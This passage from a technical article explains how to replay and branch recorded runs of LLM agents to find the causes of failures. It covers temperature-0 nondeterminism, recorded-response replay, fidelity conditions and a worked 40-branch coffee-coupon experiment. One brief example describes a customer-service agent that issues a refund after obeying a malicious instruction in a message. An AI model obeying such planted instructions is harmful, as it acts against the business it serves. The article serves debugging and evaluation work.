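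Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of a sum can affect its result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A shared server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines, an AI company, which found that the main cause of varying outputs is that batch size changes with the load on the server. People often blame parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order instead.

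These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the chosen token when the two best scores are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). A long answer contains many tokens where this can happen, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a Thinking Machines test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 completions were the same.

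Besides batching, another numerical cause of differences is the server reusing its earlier calculations for the start of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences from this reuse even with every request sent alone. This could matter for agents, since each step usually repeats most of the previous step's input.

Teams that run their own models can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the SGLang serving software that makes results independent of batch size but slows inference by 34% on average. Customers of a hosted model usually can't turn on such a mode. They may be able to set a seed, the starting number for the random draws, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed doesn't control how the server does its arithmetic.

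The model may also have changed. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) requested the model `deepseek-v4-flash` at temperature 0 for *Repair or Resample?*, a study of failed runs by teams of agents. They had no confirmed record of which version the server used, so they don't assume that the same name and temperature guarantee the same behaviour.

Websites change too. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded returned status 429 ("too many requests"). In the coffee example, the shop might have taken down the SAVE20 banner.

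Two runs can also reach the same decision but use tools differently. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The agent reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool for alerting a person.

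The number of repeats also affects how often all the runs agree. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. All three runs agree 73% of the time, but all eight agree only 43% of the time. A reviewer therefore has to decide beforehand what to compare and how many runs to make. For the coffee order, it makes sense to compare the coupon in the basket at the order summary, so that a detour to the Delivery page doesn't count as a difference.

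### Answering from the record

Recorded-response replay removes this variation by running the harness again with stored answers. During the original run, the harness saves each request to the model or a tool, together with the response. For the model's choice at step 3, an entry could look like this:

```
position   5
request    model name, settings, instructions, list of tools,
           and all messages up to the Offers page
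hash       7f3a91c4...
response   "SAVE10 takes 10% off any order..."
           browser_click { target: "e9" }
```

The hash covers the whole request, so changing a single character changes the hash. When the harness reaches this point in a later run, it builds its request, hashes it and looks for a match. If it finds one, it uses the stored response instead of contacting the model.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an agent system built around such a record. The hash for a model call covers the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. The key for a tool call combines the tool's name and a hash of its arguments.

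To replay a browser agent's run, the harness needs to store each tool call's position in the run, as Luan and colleagues' system does, along with the tool's name and arguments. Suppose the harness asks for a snapshot of the basket before and after the agent applies SAVE10. The two requests are identical, but the first result shows $50.00 and the second shows $45.00. A replay that looked up results by the content of the request alone could return the wrong one.

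When a request doesn't match the record, ActiveGraph's strict mode stops with an error at the first event that differs. In permissive mode, ActiveGraph calls the model live and adds the new response to the log.

Strict mode is the better way to check that a recording is complete. For example, if the harness puts the current time into the model's instructions, every replay will produce a different hash, and strict mode will show where. To fix this, the harness has to take the time from the recording instead of the clock. Permissive mode is useful when the reviewer has changed something on purpose and wants the model to respond to it. It's risky otherwise, because an accidental mismatch can put a new decision in the middle of what looks like the old run.

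*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses stored responses to test changes to an agent's code. The developer marks where the agent calls a model or a tool or decides what to do next, then chooses which of these steps run live and which use stored responses. In one example, an agent misread a request to sell about $1,000 of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's mistaken order but runs the trading tool live. The old tool sends the order, and a corrected tool with a spending limit blocks it.

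Chronicle numbers the calls to each marked place and stops if there are more or fewer than in the recording. This catches an extra loop or a missing retry, but not calls that happen in a different order.

Chawla and Koul tried the method on six incidents, and in each one their test failed with the faulty code and passed with the corrected code. A test that took every response from the record, including the tool's, failed with both versions because it never ran the tool's code. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests detected 51. Of the other 141, 110 couldn't have affected the result on the recorded inputs. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents and tests themselves and used simulated models, so these results show that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

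This kind of test would suit the shop agent's harness. Suppose its developers add text recognition, so that outlines include the words in images. They can run the new outline code on the stored Offers page and check that SAVE20 appears. The test needs no call to the language model, so they can run it after every change to the code. It wouldn't show whether the agent uses the coupon once the outline includes it.

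### Conditions for a faithful replay

A replay can reach the right step and still differ from the original run in some way that matters. Luan and colleagues give four conditions for avoiding this:

| Condition | How the coffee run could break it |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and settings are the same | Someone has updated the harness since the run |
| The harness does the same thing whenever it receives the same responses | It shortens the message history at random |
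| The record includes every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run | The customer's approval before step 13 is missing |
| The replay checks each request's position and content before using a stored response, and checks the steps it has rebuilt | It returns the $50.00 snapshot instead of the $45.00 one |

Meeting these conditions reproduces what the agent knew, but not its effects on the outside world. At step 5, the agent clicked "Add to basket" and the shop confirmed it. A replay can return the same confirmation while the shop's real basket is empty. If the agent then continues live from step 7, it will find nothing to apply a coupon to.

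Luan and colleagues describe three situations that avoid the problem: the earlier steps changed nothing that the later ones need, the harness can reset the site and safely repeat the changes, or the site can restore a saved state. A branch from step 3 is the first kind, because the agent had only looked at pages.

Luan and colleagues measured how much this kind of replay helps. They took 536 failed runs on web tasks and tried to reproduce each failure three times, either by starting the whole task again or by replaying the recorded steps up to the faulty one and continuing live:

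| Result | Whole task again | Replay, then live |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attempts with the same failure | 68% | 81% |
| Failures reproduced in all three attempts | 41% | 52% |

71% of the replays reused only two or three recorded steps. The advantage over starting again was 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points when the replay reused nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgements found five errors, all of them real reproductions that it had missed.

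Before relying on a replay, the reviewer also has to decide what counts as the same state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, investigated this with AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They took 71 failed runs by an old GPT-4o agent and executed its recorded code again without calling the model. They did this once with the declared settings and once with an extra rule that reset the random-number generator before each step. A run passed if two separate attempts matched the original:

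| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict | 70 | 70 |

With the strictest check, the two methods differed by 26 runs. Most of this gap came from printed login tokens with different expiry times, and it shrank to four runs when the printed output didn't have to match. In those four, the databases contained different data, although the test verdict was the same.

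Ignoring the printed output is risky because a live agent reads it and could react to a difference. Even two reconstructions that pass the strictest check can behave differently later. Liu and Lu found a pair in which one reconstruction had produced the same token for two logins, so logging out of one session ended both, and the program's next request failed. In the other reconstruction, the tokens were different and the same request worked.

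The shop could have a similar problem. Two copies might both show the Offers page and an empty basket, but in one of them the customer's session might be about to expire. The agent in that copy would soon reach a login page, and the reviewer might blame its behaviour on the change at step 3. The reviewer can't compare everything, so they should concentrate on what the agent will read or use before the run ends. Here, that includes the offers, the price, the basket, the login and the model's full input.

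### From a replay to a branch

A full replay of the coffee run, like a script made from it, doesn't call the model. Step 3 always repeats the stored click on "Coffee sets", so neither can show whether the missing text influenced the choice.

To test a cause, the reviewer needs a branch, a new run that starts from a reconstructed earlier step. The harness uses the recorded responses up to that step and then lets the model respond live, with or without a change to its input.

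Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists five ways to start a branch. Applied to the coffee run, they could look like this:

| What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Asks the model again without changing anything | Repeat the model call at step 3 |
| Forces a different action | Take a screenshot of the Offers page at step 3 |
| Replaces an observation | Add the banner's text to the outline |
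| Edits the earlier history | Remove the line about SAVE10 from the model's earlier reasoning |
| Changes the model | Use a different model from step 3 onwards |

The first changes only the random draw, so it shows how much the result varies by chance. It can mislead a reviewer who uses it to compare steps, because repeating an early step also makes the model decide every later step again. An unimportant early step can then seem to have caused the failure.

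Shah's example is a customer-service agent that looks up an order, decides to give a refund because of a malicious instruction in a message, and then issues the refund. Rerunning the agent from the lookup may prevent the refund, but only because the agent gets another chance to make the later decision. Shah therefore looks for the last step where deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. After that step, the refund is effectively certain.

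Some failures have two causes that work together. The coffee order went wrong because the outline lacked the banner's text and the agent didn't take a screenshot. Correcting either one might have prevented the mistake, so testing them separately would make each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over combinations of the other steps. In a simulated run where two steps had to fail together, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an unrelated third step about zero. Before rounding, the values added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

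These tests used simulations whose causes Shah had planted, so they don't show how well the method works on real browser runs. The software also measures how often its replays repeat the recorded actions, but the paper gives no figure for this action-match rate. Shah does note that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

Other tools let a developer make such changes by hand. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum, Bettini and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's platform for testing agents in simulated apps such as email, a calendar and a shop. A developer can go back to an earlier event, edit the agent's thought or tool call, and run the scenario from there. The simulation behaves the same way given the same starting state and seed, so it is much easier to restore than a live website. The paper reports no tests of whether the feature helps developers find errors.

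Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested a similar tool, AGDebugger, with users. It saves each agent's state before every message, so the user can go back to any message, edit it and continue from there. In the main study, eight people each had 30 minutes to correct one failed run. One task was to find how many at bats a baseball player had in 1977.

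The participants rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5 on average, but only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. Of the participants' 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits had less effect because so much of the old conversation was still in the model's input, though two successes are too few to establish this.

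Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents' behaviour also varied by chance. One eventually resorted to writing an instruction in capital letters. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times.

### Forty branches from step 3

The reviewer starts with a copy of the shop that they can reset to a saved state. The copy has the same pages, prices, coupons and banner the real shop had during the run, along with a test account and card.

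For each branch, the harness resets the shop and takes the model's outputs for steps 1 and 2 from the record. It carries out those two actions in a real browser, because a stored response wouldn't move the browser to the Offers page. It then checks that the new page and outline match the stored ones, including labels such as `e9`.

From step 3, the model runs live with its original version and settings. In half of the branches, its input is unchanged. In the other half, the harness adds one line below the image in the outline:

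```
- img "Coffee offers" [ref=e6]
- text: Coffee sets: 20% off with SAVE20
- text: 10% off your order with SAVE10
```

The agent can take any route from there. When it tries to click "Pay", the harness blocks the click, ends the branch and records which coupon is in the basket. The harness should do this in its own code, because telling the model not to pay would change its input and might affect its other choices.

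The reviewer decides in advance to run 20 branches of each kind and alternates between them, so that a change in the model's server during the afternoon would affect both groups about equally. Suppose these are the results:

| Input at step 3 | Branches that used SAVE20 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| With the banner's text | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |

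The intervals show roughly which long-run rates fit the results. They come from Wilson's method, which Shah also uses and which works reasonably well for small samples. The difference between the groups is 75 percentage points, and Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals to show how uncertain it is. Let $p_1$ be the share with the text and $p_2$ the share without it, with intervals from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$. The lower end is

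$$(p_1-p_2)-\sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-p_2)^2} = 0.75-\sqrt{0.210^2+0.201^2} \approx 0.46$$

and the upper end is

$$(p_1-p_2)+\sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2+(p_2-l_2)^2} = 0.75+\sqrt{0.098^2+0.072^2} \approx 0.87$$

Adding the text made the agent between about 46 and 87 percentage points more likely to use SAVE20, which is strong evidence that the missing text was a major cause of the $45.00 order.

The individual branches are worth reading too. In the two unchanged branches that used SAVE20, the agent had taken a screenshot of the Offers page, so the original run could have succeeded by luck, although it usually wouldn't have. In three of the branches with the text, the agent still used SAVE10. The missing text can't explain those three errors, so the developers shouldn't expect a better outline to prevent every such mistake.

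The result applies to this model, this task and this page. Forty branches from one run don't show how often image banners mislead the agent in other shops. The developers would need to run the agent on different pages to find that out.

### One success and no control

If the reviewer had added the text and run only one branch, seeing the agent pay $40.00 would not have been enough to show that the text was responsible. The agent also used SAVE20 in 10% of the unchanged branches, so a useless edit tested once would have about a 10% chance of appearing to work. If the reviewer tried five useless edits, once each, the chance of at least one apparent success would be $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%.

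Newcombe's method also gives reason for caution. If the one changed branch succeeds and the one unchanged branch fails, the interval for the difference in success rates runs from −12 to 100 percentage points, so the edit may have had no effect.

Real agents' results vary enough between runs to affect a replay test. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. In 39 cases, at least one repeat failed.

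A rerun can reach the right answer without correcting the original mistake. One agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the pages the agent read didn't contain the weather records. In a second run, the agent still lacked the records but guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and that happened to be the accepted answer.

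In the main experiment, restarting the task up to three times corrected 6.9% of the failures. Branching once from a suspicious step, with an instruction about the apparent problem, corrected 20.2%. Branching from a random step without such an instruction corrected 3.7%, so going back isn't enough by itself. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing a better step from that of the instruction.

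The unchanged branches are a control. They show how often the agent uses SAVE20 without the edit and guard against accidental differences between the branches and the original run. For instance, the provider may have updated the model since the order to a version that takes more screenshots. If 16 of 20 unchanged branches used SAVE20, a reviewer would learn almost nothing about the banner from seeing 17 of 20 branches with the added text use it. A reviewer who had run only the changed branches would have attributed the whole improvement to the text.

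Any new line about coffee sets might have made the agent look more closely at the offers, and the unchanged branches can't rule this out. The reviewer could test it with a third group of branches that gets a harmless line, such as "Coffee sets: now in three colours". If those branches also rarely used SAVE20, the coupon text itself must have made the difference. Liu and Lu describe a method, ReplayRCA, with a similar safeguard. It compares each changed action with a matching run that keeps the original action.

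### What the branches cost

If every branch takes as many steps as the original run, each one needs 11 live model calls, from step 3 to the attempted payment at step 13. Forty branches need 440 calls. Starting from step 1 would take 520, so reusing the recorded steps saves only 15%.

The saving is larger when the suspected mistake comes late in the run. In Nakajima's example, a 200-step run is changed at step 150, so the first 149 steps need no new calls. In the coffee run, a branch from step 12 would need only two new calls.

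Testing every step would take many more model calls. Twenty unchanged branches from each of the first 13 steps would need 1,820, so it makes more sense to read the trace first and run branches from one or two likely steps.

Smaller groups may also be enough when the effect is large. If none of five unchanged branches used SAVE20 and four of five changed ones did, Newcombe's interval would run from 19 to 96 points. That is imprecise, but it would justify improving the outline. The reviewer should still choose the number of branches beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real effect.

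Even ten branches may not be worth running for a single $5.00 mistake. They are easier to justify when the harness places thousands of orders or the error could cost much more.

### Actions and sites that can't be reset

A branch that sends an email or pays for an order has real effects, just as rerunning a recorded script does. AGDebugger can restore an agent's memory to its state before it sent an email, but Epperson and colleagues note that it can't unsend the email. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools only in a sandbox, a separate environment where they can do no harm, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools.

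Many websites have no copy that can be reset. AGDebugger uses what Epperson and colleagues call a "good enough" checkpoint, which stores the page's address and scroll position but not its running scripts or the data on the site's server. This may be enough for reading an encyclopedia, but it would not reliably restore a shopping basket, since opening the same address could show an item left over from the previous branch.

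The harness can show the model the recorded Offers page with the extra text and return other recorded pages as the agent asks for them. But the record has no response to an action the original agent never took, such as entering SAVE20. Khatchadourian points out that a replay needs a rule for such unmatched calls. Making up a total of $40.00 would let the run continue, but the rest of the branch would then depend on a guess about the shop.

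It's safer to stop at that point and test only whether the banner's text changes the model's next output. The reviewer can give the model the recorded input at step 3, with and without the text, and save the output without carrying out any action. Each branch then needs only one model call and no website. If most of the outputs with the text include a plan to use SAVE20, and few of the others do, the text affects the plan. The test doesn't show whether the agent would have followed the plan through to checkout.

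The reviewer could also run branches on the live shop with a new account and block the payment. This may be reasonable if the banner is still there and the shop allows automated visits, although rerunning steps would carry the usual risks, such as using up a single-use coupon.
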